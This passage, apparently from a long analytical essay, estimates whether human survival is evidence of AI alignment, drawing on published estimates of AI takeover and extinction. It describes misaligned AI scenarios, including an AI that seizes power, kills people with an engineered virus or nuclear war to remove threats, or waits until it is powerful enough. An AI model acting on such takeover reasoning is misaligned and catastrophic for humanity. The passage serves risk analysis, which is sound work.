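Svarc's point is a reasonable defence of the article's estimate, but it weakens the optimist's case on our question. An AI whose goals conflict with people's but that leaves them alive is a success for alignment in the article's sense and misaligned in ours. If such AIs are common, *s* is higher, and survivors have less reason to think that their AI shares their values.

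Vredenburgh doubts that a technical plateau would be safe. AI systems too weak to attack humanity could still spread through banks, governments and armies and gradually make them fragile, until a shock caused them to fail together. Financial crises happen this way, without any bank planning them. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AIs caused extinction over hundreds of years, then by their definition the AIs were powerful enough to be dangerous and there was no technical plateau. This keeps their definition consistent, but it also means that people couldn't tell they had reached a safe plateau just by seeing that AI had stopped improving.

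The remaining replies concern how a ban might happen. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could create the political pressure for one. Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery and unemployed Americans have little influence over Chinese AI policy, though they note that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol because of an old worry about automation. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims as a mere means. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want to make use of accidents that happen, not to cause them. These arguments affect how many survivors live without very powerful AI, but they have little bearing on whether such AI is aligned where it has been built.

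### Misaligned AI that doesn't take over

Misaligned AI could exist but never take over, either because oversight works or because rival AIs hold one another back. Arguments that misaligned AI would kill everyone often leave out this possibility and begin with what an AI would do once it was in charge.

To separate the two steps, let *r* now be the probability of takeover given misalignment, P(takeover | M). (In the previous section the letter stood for survival given alignment, which we don't need here.) Let *v* be the probability that people survive a takeover. If people always survive when there is no takeover, then

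*s* = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *v*

Suppose, again for illustration, that *r* is 0.6 and *v* is 0.02, so a takeover kills everyone 98% of the time. Then *s* is 0.4 + 0.012, or about 0.41, and almost all of that comes from the 40% chance that misaligned AI doesn't take over. With a prior of 0.3 for alignment, the probability of misalignment given survival is 49%.

If an AI in power would have no reason to keep people alive, *v* is small, but *s* would still be 0.4 even if *v* were zero. To get *s* down to 0.1 with *v* at 0.02, misaligned AI would have to take over about 92% of the time.

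In this example, almost all the survival under misaligned AI (0.4 out of 0.412) comes from cases where no takeover happens. The AI in those cases could be a paperclip maximiser that people can still switch off, so a high *s* doesn't show that near misses are common. In the 2021 exchange, both the sceptic and the pessimist mostly pictured an AI that had already taken over, and asked what it would want to do with people.

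Unlike people whom an AI has spared, these survivors are still in control and might be able to replace the AI with an aligned one. But the AI might take over later. *r* has to cover the same period as *s*, and it will probably be higher for a millennium than for a decade.

The assumption that people always survive without a takeover is a little too optimistic, since terrorists might use an AI to design a pandemic, or governments might use one to fight a more destructive war. If people survive only 90% of the time without a takeover, *s* in the example drops slightly, from 0.41 to 0.37.

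### Christiano's 2023 estimates

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published his guesses at the probabilities of several bad outcomes. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by AI that people build and 7% for takeover by AI that those systems build later. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems govern the world and don't share human values or care much about helping people, so an aligned AI in charge wouldn't count.

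He gave a 20% probability that most people die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as war or terrorism, account for 9. He also gave a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. That includes all takeovers, the 9% in which most people die some other way, and a further 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, or people "driving ourselves crazy".

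We can turn these into 100 worlds and then remove the 20 where most people die.

| Outcome | Worlds out of 100 | Share of the 80 where most people live |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most people die | 11 | – |
| Takeover, and most people live | 11 | about 14% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9 | – |
| Future ruined in some other way | 15 | about 19% |
| None of these | 54 | 67.5% |

Learning that most people are alive lowers the probability of takeover from 22% to about 14% and raises the probability that the future isn't ruined from 54% to 67.5%. Both changes are in the direction the Bayesian argument predicts, but they are modest because, on these figures, most people live through half of all takeovers, far more than the 2% in the example above. Christiano thought that people would survive mainly because AI systems might care about them a little.

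However, Christiano explained that by "most people die" he meant more than half of all humans, so some of the worlds we removed still have survivors. If humanity survives half of the takeovers that kill most people, and every mass death without a takeover is an extinction, then worlds with a takeover make up about 19% of those where humanity survives. The ten-year limit causes the opposite error, because the table counts an AI that takes over and kills people twenty years later as one that let them live.

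The estimates also don't give us *r* directly, because Christiano didn't say how likely he thought misalignment was. But since takeover in his sense requires misalignment, *r* is 0.22 divided by the probability of misalignment. Someone who accepted his 22% and had a prior of 0.3 for alignment would get an *r* of about 0.31, which makes *s* much higher than the value assumed in most versions of the Bayesian argument. The likelihood of takeover also depends on how hard people try to prevent it. Christiano thought that takeover by AI that people build would be about 50% likely, instead of 15%, if nobody tried to prevent it.

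Christiano said that these numbers had half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another. They date from 2023 and may no longer reflect his views, though people comparing forecasts have continued to quote them.

### Bad futures with aligned AI

By Christiano's figures, if most people survive, a ruined future without an AI takeover is more likely (19%) than a takeover (14%). So even if survivors knew that no AI had taken over, they would still have reason to worry about their future.

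Vredenburgh raises a similar worry in her reply to the survival stories. She thinks that a world where people survive with extremely low wellbeing should count as an existential catastrophe, on a par with extinction or a widespread loss of autonomy. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition leaves out such a world, but they doubt that it is likely. They consider three futures, in which people and AIs coexist peacefully, people control AIs, or AIs control people. They find it hard to see how either of the first two could make people miserable for long, unless controlling the AIs took up so many resources that people had only enough left to subsist. If AIs were in control and competing with people for resources, Cappelen and colleagues question why the AIs would reduce people to subsistence instead of wiping them out.

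I think this oversimplifies the future in which people control AIs, because it treats people as a single group. Two rival governments could each use an obedient AI to fight a war that neither wanted. A majority could permanently commit everyone to a moral view that they would have rejected after another century of thought. A small group could also use obedient AIs to rule everyone else, although we have already classed a tyrant's AI as misaligned. Christiano's 15% probably includes some of this last risk, so we can't treat all of it as the risk of a bad future under aligned AI.

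That risk depends on how well societies recover from mistakes. One commenter, whose estimates of takeover risk were close to Christiano's, was more sceptical about the other ways of ruining the future, because he thinks the world is robust and that ruining it would take active effort. Christiano agreed that the world is fairly robust against extinction, but not against takeover or these other failures, since nothing outside the system would correct them. The survivors of a war that has killed millions have every reason to end it, but people who have used AI to lock in their own beliefs may not notice that anything has gone wrong, and an AI that faithfully pursues what they now value might have no reason to tell them.

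## Would a misaligned AI that had taken over let people live?

If misaligned AI always takes over, then *s*, the chance that people survive misaligned AI, is the same as *v*, the chance that they survive a takeover. Guesses at *v* range from almost zero to about three quarters. Most people who make these guesses think that an AI with effectively all power would kill everyone if it had no reason to keep people alive, but they disagree about whether it would have a reason.

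### What an indifferent AI would do

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity if it were completely indifferent to people. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. Soares recalled from an old calculation, which he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that started earlier could get to more of them.

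Soares rejects the objection that the AI could leave the Earth alone because it holds very little energy compared with the rest of the universe. He argues that the AI can take both, and will take the biosphere if it contains more energy than extracting it would use. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, would freeze the Earth and kill everyone.

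The AI would also have reason to worry about people, who have just built one superintelligence and could build another with different goals. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to prevent that. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the energy this took wouldn't be large compared with the energy needed to keep that person alive.

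People could die even if the AI neither feared them nor wanted their atoms. MIRI expects self-replicating machinery to spread so fast that its waste and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Paul Christiano thinks this is a much more important danger than the Dyson sphere.

People might be able to make themselves useful to a misaligned AI. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. Stealing is the AI's best option if nobody punishes it, and its worst if somebody does. So the AI buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They will do that only if punishing the theft leaves them better off than letting it go.

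After a takeover nobody can punish the AI, but Thompson argues that it might still not take everything people have. If there are rival AIs and people can flee to them, an AI that takes too much loses its source of income. If there is only one AI and people have nowhere to go, it is like an autocrat who taxes his subjects. Taking everything this year leaves less to take next year, so a patient AI takes only part. Even an AI with no long-term stake in people might have to pay for goods in advance, since it can't steal what nobody has produced yet. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish or escape the AI and it doesn't care about future income.

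This depends on people producing something the AI can't get more efficiently without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm pays the AI 10 units a year in tax, and that the same land covered in machines would produce 1,000. A patient AI would clear the farm and build the machines. MIRI makes this objection to arguments from comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trade. People stopped keeping most of their horses once they had cars, and the remaining horses depend largely on people's affection. Thompson's autocrat therefore seems most plausible soon after a takeover, while the AI still relies on human labour.

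Soares's argument leaves open whether the AI would be indifferent, as he stressed several times in the comments. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that it would be. Their two central points, given on the *Resources for Chapter 5* page of the book's online supplement, are that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about people even a little.

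### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them. But he thinks an AI that took over would probably have one, and guesses that a takeover has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

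He uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power held by any civilisation that began on Earth. The AIs must have gone egregiously against their developer's intentions, and no other group of people may control them. Power that AIs acquire through trade doesn't count if they mostly keep their side of the deals. His estimate therefore excludes an AI that obeys a tyrant, although we have classed such an AI as misaligned.

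"Extinction" here means that every human in the universe is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Some people who might look alive count as dead, such as someone whose mind the AI has rewired, without consent, into an extremely different person. An *upload*, a person whose brain the AI has scanned and now runs as software, counts as alive if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection. It isn't extinction if people make an informed choice to die out.

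The estimate starts from how few resources the AI would give up by sparing people. It could put everyone in shelters before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Some galaxies would recede out of reach during the delay, but he thinks the loss would probably be well below one billionth of the resources that the AI will eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people, though probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

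Christiano had made a similar argument in a comment on Soares's post. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they don't believe in.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at perhaps 85%. The AI might care about people slightly, or somebody else might reward it for sparing them. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or it might be racing other AIs and unable to agree with them to slow down. It might also simply never get round to something so far down its list. (People and their organisations are bad at tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of their work.)

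Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70%. He also allows a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly further. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, without a separate calculation.

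The table shows his guesses for all three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | about 25% of people die on average |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. (If we treat the three risks as independent and have people face them in turn, the total is about 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.) In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

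### Would slight caring be enough?

This estimate depends largely on what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that even a billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. An AI might prefer a world with people to the same world without them, and still prefer the extra galaxy to the people. The commenter compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

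Another commenter calculated how much an AI that wants computing power would give up by letting people live. Suppose each person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live comfortably. If the AI turned that matter into the best possible computer, the computer could do as much in one second as all of today's computers could in about 3 billion years.

Greenblatt replied that the shopper's slight preference for apples is weaker than what he means by slight caring. He means that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however large the total turned out to be. He conceded that an AI would not spare people if it cared only about how the universe's matter ends up arranged, but he thinks other kinds of motives are fairly natural. He argued that even people with utilitarian leanings probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

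His critics thought this describes people better than AI. One said that caring in proportion to one's wealth is a poor fit for systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results. Another argued that it comes from people's insensitivity to scale, which a superintelligence is unlikely to share because such insensitivity would badly damage its other abilities. Greenblatt thinks some of an AI's preferences plausibly would not grow in proportion to its resources. The small share of resources needed to spare people can't settle the disagreement, because a billionth of the total is still an entire galaxy.

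Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit in the right way, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes similarly called respect for the wishes of existing beings a very narrow target. Greenblatt pointed out that people have some of this respect even though the target is narrow. The commenter replied that this generalises from a single example.

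If an AI does act on its small motives, some of them may favour using the Earth for something else. It might slightly want to maximise some measure of economic growth there, or to fill the planet with another kind of intelligent life. Greenblatt answered that an AI can destroy the Earth and still keep people alive using few resources, and that he had already allowed for AIs that want to do something terrible to people. He was more willing to accept the objection that an AI that cares about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would need many more resources to protect everything it cares about.

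Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader version of the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement. Preferences interact, so people who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to conserve people might likewise edit them. Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret this in many bad ways. It might grant every wish within a small energy budget until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or put digital copies of them in a simulation where the first person to master the system becomes permanent dictator.

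Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to care about people even this much. But people survive in some of these examples, at least if digital people count. They are reasons to expect a bad life under a slightly caring AI, and do little to show that such an AI would cause extinction. If they were common, *v* would be high and survival would be weak evidence of alignment. (Whether these AIs would count as near misses is a separate question.)

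### Would anyone pay the AI to spare people?

Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his hope came from trade and 40% from the AI's own kindness. In the simplest kind of trade, an AI spreading through space might meet an alien civilisation that would reward it for having kept people alive.

A stranger possibility is *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. In Christiano's example, people elsewhere in a very large universe have kept control of their future. They could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict with humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that really has won can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations, and kindness would use almost none of its resources.

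In the comments, Greenblatt gave separate probabilities for the two motives. He put about 35% on AIs intrinsically caring enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive, though he said roughly 50% in another comment. He put about 75% on trade giving them reason to spend that much. The second estimate is conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody offering it more to do something else.

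If both assumptions hold and the two motives are independent, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to the 85% in his notes. But if, for illustration, only half of AIs care about acausal trade and there are no other buyers, that chance falls to 59%. By his method, industrial expansion would then kill a high fraction of people in about half of all takeovers, twice as often as he estimated. The two motives are also not fully independent. Greenblatt agreed that if people, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other people, this would count against both.

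One critic accepted that there might be buyers but doubted that they would want people to go on living as they do now. The AI has to decide what to do with people before it knows who is out there. If it stores everyone as data, it can sell the data to curious aliens who want specimens, and it can rebuild the solar system later for a buyer who wants living people. Some buyers might prefer untouched copies to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. The critic thought trade was less than 50% likely to save people from something like death, and said that only uncertainty about the reasoning kept the figure above 1%. The critic thought kindness was at most about 25% likely to save them, and probably much less, but called Greenblatt's 35% high rather than crazy.

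Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that the people themselves considered about as bad as death. He also argued that an AI saves little by storing people instead of keeping them physically alive. Most of what it loses comes from the initial delay, because it has to round people up whether it plans to scan them or shelter them. After that, giving them even a whole star would take a negligible share of its resources. The critic was persuaded that keeping people alive would take few extra resources, but still thought aliens were unlikely to want just what living people want, because there are so many things aliens could want.

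A reader of the copy on Redwood Research's blog was more pessimistic, and put the chance that the AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences the AI picked up in training, 1% to acausal trade with people in other branches of the universe, and 5–10% to aliens. The reader argued that if AI kills everyone in our branch, it probably does so in almost all of them, so people in the few surviving branches would have little to offer in trade. The reader also argued that any aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for losing them.

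The reader justifies the first 1% by arguing that if training could give an AI a lasting concern for people, alignment work would have gone so well that there would probably be no takeover. A takeover is therefore evidence that the AI doesn't care about people. This is a fair reason not to judge AIs that seize power by how kind AIs are in general. But Greenblatt's estimate is already conditional on takeover, and he thinks an AI could be misaligned enough to take over and still care a little.

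### Killing people in order to win

A small motive to spare people won't help much if killing them makes the takeover more likely to succeed, as several commenters thought it would. As long as the AI isn't all-powerful, people can fire missiles at it, sabotage it or build a competitor. An engineered virus would remove all these threats once there were enough robots to keep industry running.

Greenblatt compared a takeover to a coup, which usually kills only a small part of a country's population. Killing many people early might provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could gain power until it no longer needed to kill anyone. It might also want human allies for a while. Commenters objected that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, and an AI wouldn't. This weakens the comparison with coups, but not the argument for waiting.

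One commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, which would harm people more than machines. Greenblatt thought a large exchange would probably kill less than 25% of people, and the commenter conceded that his information on nuclear winter was out of date. Killing enough people to win is far short of killing everyone, which is why Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average but have only a 5% chance of causing extinction.

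Greenblatt and Christiano think that conflict among AIs makes things worse for people. If there are many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death. Delaying its plans by a few days to spare people hardly matters to a single AI with no rivals, but an AI at war might lose because of the delay. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. So the rivalry between misaligned AIs that might prevent a takeover in Dung's "multipolar" worlds could be deadly for people if the AIs have already taken power.

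### What the estimates do to the Bayesian argument

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction makes *v* 0.75. If misalignment always leads to takeover and the prior is even, then, as we found earlier, the probability of misalignment given survival is 43%, compared with 2% if *v* is 0.02. The table adds two intermediate cases and a lower prior of 0.2. The priors and the *v* of 0.02 are illustrative. In the second row, we use the blog reader's upper limit of 15% as *v*, assuming that an AI with no motive to spare people kills them all.

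| Source of *v* | *v* | Misalignment given survival, *a* = 0.5 | Misalignment given survival, *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain extinction | 0.02 | 2% | 7% |
| Upper limit from the reader of Redwood's blog | 0.15 | 13% | 38% |
| Greenblatt's first figures under Soares's post | 0.67 | 40% | 73% |
| Greenblatt's 2025 notes | 0.75 | 43% | 75% |

The third row comes from a comment in which Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it then kills everyone. He later lowered the first number to perhaps 20%. He became more pessimistic again in the comments on his 2025 notes, where he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people from 25% to 35%, and gave 25% for something "effectively like extinction". It isn't clear whether this 25% covers every cause or just industrial expansion. If it covers just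 expansion, adding the other two causes brings the chance of extinction to 34%, and the answer for a prior of 0.5 falls from 43% to 40%.

These revisions hardly affect the posterior. Moving from Greenblatt's view to near-certain extinction changes it enormously, at least when alignment starts at even odds. But people who expect near-certain extinction rarely think alignment is that likely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, which leaves less than 10% for alignment and every other way of surviving. If *v* is just as low as *a*, the posterior is close to 50%. With both at 0.02, for example, the probability of misalignment given survival is 49%.

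The disagreement about *v* also matters less if misaligned AI doesn't always take over. In the previous section's example, it takes over in 60% of cases, and people always survive in the rest. With an even prior, the probability of misalignment given survival is then 46% if *v* is 0.75 and 29% if *v* is 0.02. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, compared with 41 if misaligned AI always takes over.

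A person's own survival is slightly stronger evidence of alignment than humanity's survival. On Greenblatt's numbers, about half of all people die in a takeover, so any one person has about a 50% chance of living through it, compared with a 75% chance that humanity survives. If aligned AI spares everyone, someone who starts from an even prior and finds that they are alive should put the probability of misalignment at one in three, rather than the 43% they would get from humanity's survival alone. They would presumably also know how many others had died, which would be much more informative.

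### Who counts as a survivor

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Soares called it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. If that AI then built an "optimised" imitation of humanity, he would count the real humans as dead. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival if people would be fine with it on reflection, but he counts people as dead if their stored copies are never run.

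To see how much this matters, imagine 100 takeovers, 75 of which end in survival by Greenblatt's definition. The breakdown below is invented. In 50 of the 75, a large population keeps living in physical bodies. In 10, the AI keeps a small captive group, and in the other 15, people live only as uploads and accept this. In 10 of the 25 extinctions, the AI has stored copies of people but never runs them.

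| What counts as survival | Takeovers that people survive | Misalignment given survival, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only large physical populations | 50 | 33% |
| Small captive groups as well | 60 | 38% |
| Accepted uploads as well | 75 | 43% |
| Stored copies as well | 85 | 46% |

A broader definition of survival makes survival weaker evidence of alignment. The effect is modest here, but it can be much larger for a pessimist. Suppose that physical people survive only 2 takeovers out of 100, and that in 30 of the others the AI keeps stored copies of people to sell. The probability of misalignment given survival is then 2% if the copies don't count as survivors and 24% if they do. Two people who agree on what the AI would do could therefore give very different answers because they define survival differently.

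The definition of survival has to apply to aligned AI too. People with an aligned AI might choose to leave their bodies and live as uploads, so a strict definition lowers both survival probabilities in the formula, but the table includes only one of these reductions.

Greenblatt said that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths wouldn't change his numbers much, because he expects an AI that saves people to keep them physically alive. It could change the numbers much more for the critic who expected buyers to prefer stored copies.

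### What the surveys asked

Most surveys don't ask whether people would survive a takeover. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

We can't work out *v* from these answers, because the question combines extinction and disempowerment, which *v* is supposed to separate. Two respondents thinking only of AI takeover could both answer 25%. One could mean 24% extinction and 1% disempowerment, so that people survive one takeover in 25. The other could mean 2% extinction and 23% disempowerment, so that people survive 23 in 25. The question also isn't restricted to misaligned AI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.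 Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025 asked how likely mass loss of life would be if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. They asked separately about disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median answer to each question was 15%. Taken at face value, this means that half of these bad outcomes involve mass death, which is similar to Christiano's estimate that most people would survive in half of all takeovers. But only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and no more than seven answered the one about disempowerment.

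A catastrophe can also cause mass death without causing extinction. One of the milder ones on the polls' list killed 10% of people, which humanity would easily survive. In another of the polls, 21 people gave the mildest outcome they would still call "doom", and about 80% of them did not include disempowerment. Many people's "probability of doom" may therefore leave out takeovers that humanity survives. Estimating *v* would require asking people how likely it is that nobody is left alive, supposing that misaligned AI has already taken over.

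## Is a near miss more likely than full success?

Assuming people always survive a near miss and never survive a wide one, whether survivors probably have aligned AI depends only on the ratio of *n*, the prior probability of a near miss, to *a*, the prior probability of alignment. The pessimist in the 2021 exchange thinks *n* is larger, because alignment is a tiny target surrounded by a wide band of near misses. The sceptic thinks the band is thin, because developers who miss the target usually miss it by so much that nobody survives.

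### Losing one value

The case for a wide band is older than the exchange. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" shape it. (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.)

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this last case is possible.

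Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't come to want novelty for its own sake just by being intelligent, since humans got that desire from their particular evolution. Trying new things is useful, but only up to a point, so most minds with a goal would explore for a while and then keep using the best option they had found.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one of the omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would be. People also don't survive in all of his examples. The mind that replays one experience may have replaced humanity, and in the world without consciousness nobody is left. An AI can therefore have nearly all human values and still end the human race, so *p*, the probability that people survive a near miss, is probably below 1.

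### An incomplete objective

Yudkowsky gives examples rather than a proof. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result in a simple mathematical model. A human gives an AI an objective that mentions only some of the things she cares about, and the AI changes the world to score better on it. They make these assumptions:

- The world has *L* attributes, and the human's utility *U* rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.
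- Resources are limited. The resource cost *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the AI reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The AI's objective mentions fewer than *L* attributes and rises with each one it mentions.
- The AI eventually pushes its objective as high as the resources allow.

(Utility, cost and the objective are also all continuous, so they never jump.)

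If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's objective ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the AI could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

That might be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very low. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The AI will eventually push utility down to any given level or below, however terrible, provided that an attribute missing from its objective can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under some further conditions, diminishing returns are enough to guarantee compactness.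 Returns diminish in this sense if another unit of an attribute is worth less relative to its cost the more people have of it, and this relative worth shrinks towards zero.

For an example with two goods and one budget, let *x* be the amount of manufactured goods and *y* the quality of the air. The AI has 10 units of resources to divide between them, so *x* + *y* can be at most 10. Air quality can be negative, meaning that the air is harmful, and dirtier methods of production free up resources for making more goods. People's utility is

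*U* = 2 − 2^(−*x*) − 2^(−*y*)

so each extra unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. The AI's objective is *x* alone.

| Lowest possible air quality | Goods (*x*) | Air quality (*y*) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (the best division for people) | 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 15 | −5 | −30 |
| −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

The last three rows show what the AI chooses with the same objective but different floors on air quality. When the floor drops from −5 to −10, people gain less than 0.0001 units of utility from the additional goods and lose almost 1,000 from the worse air.

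The theorem describes what happens if an objective is incomplete. It doesn't cover how often developers would leave something out, so we can't use it to find the ratio of *n* to *a*. Whether anyone survives also depends on what they leave out. If the objective omits people's survival, the AI will drive that attribute to its lowest level, which is extinction, as in the sceptic's picture of an AI pursuing a proxy. The theorem describes a near miss with survivors only if the objective protects people's lives and omits something else they need.

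### Which errors matter?

Adding something to an AI's goals can be much less harmful than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values*, a blog post, considers an AI that maximises *U* + *W*, where *U* captures everything people value and *W* is some unrelated goal that can contribute at most one unit. The AI would give up some of *U* only if *W* made up for the loss, so it would never give up more than one unit. If the best possible world is worth 1,000 to people, they get at least 999. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once people have fully specified them, but fragile while people are still defining them.

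A commenter on the post pointed out that a process can produce a lot of something even when that isn't the goal. The modern economy emits a great deal of carbon dioxide, though no one is trying to maximise emissions. An AI might similarly leave people some autonomy because autonomous people are more useful for its other goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes this possibility, because an attribute left out of the AI's objective only competes for resources and never helps to produce anything else. If clean air made factory workers more productive, the AI in the example would keep some of it, but only as much as the factories needed.

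In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on how hard the AI optimises. He defines value fragility as the claim that if an agent optimises the future very intensely for one set of values, the result will be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. He neither endorses nor rejects the claim, and would like a more rigorous account of when it holds.

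Mild optimisation can be harmless even when an AI's values are wrong. If people in the example start with 2 units of goods and 8 of air quality, an AI that cares only about goods makes their lives better until it reaches 5 and 5, and makes them worse only after that. Carlsmith imagines an AI whose developers want it to be helpful, harmless and honest, but which ends up with slightly odd versions of all three concepts. In most situations it might behave much like an AI with the right concepts. Its behaviour would probably diverge widely only if it searched through far stranger options than people normally consider.

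Carlsmith also thinks the paperclip maximiser is a misleading guide to small errors, because maximising paperclips is very far from what humans value. A real AI might have many goals, and some might be rules about how to act rather than outcomes to maximise.

He separates the fragility of human values from the question of whether different minds would come to share values after enough reflection. Human values could be fragile even if a wide range of minds would arrive at them on reflection. Developers could then succeed with many kinds of mind, since they would only need to create one that would reach the right values by reflecting. But if values are fragile and reflection doesn't bring minds together, the same problem arises between people, because a universe optimised for your neighbour's considered values might be nearly worthless by yours.

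One participant in a different discussion objected that people are all near misses to one another. If most people would accept a future shaped by some other decent person, then a near miss must be further from their values to be harmful than the strongest versions of fragility imply. But no person has ever had the power to reshape galaxies, so our experience of living with people who have different values is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them did.

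### Why failures might skip the near misses

The two failures the sceptic considers typical, the proxy and the daemon, both end in extinction because the concept of a person is complicated and the AI's goals don't contain it.

The wiki entry *Complexity of value*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, gives a reason to think that this concept won't get into an AI's goals by accident. According to the entry, an AI that gets no further advice from people once it is finished would need a large amount of information in its goals to do acceptably good things. The entry says no solution is both simple and "non-meta", but this doesn't rule out a simple goal that refers indirectly to what people want.

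If an AI's goals protect people, something in its training probably put a correct concept of a person into those goals. The same process may also have conveyed other human values, such as freedom and friendship. Suppose a stranger hands you a flawless translation of one difficult page of a Japanese novel. You would expect the next page to be good too, because the most likely explanation for the first is that the stranger knows Japanese. Similarly, the correct concept of a person might be there because the AI's developers found a way to teach it human values.

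This would answer the pessimist who asks why an AI good enough to keep people alive should get most other things right, but only if the AI's errors about different values tend to occur together.

### Independent and shared errors

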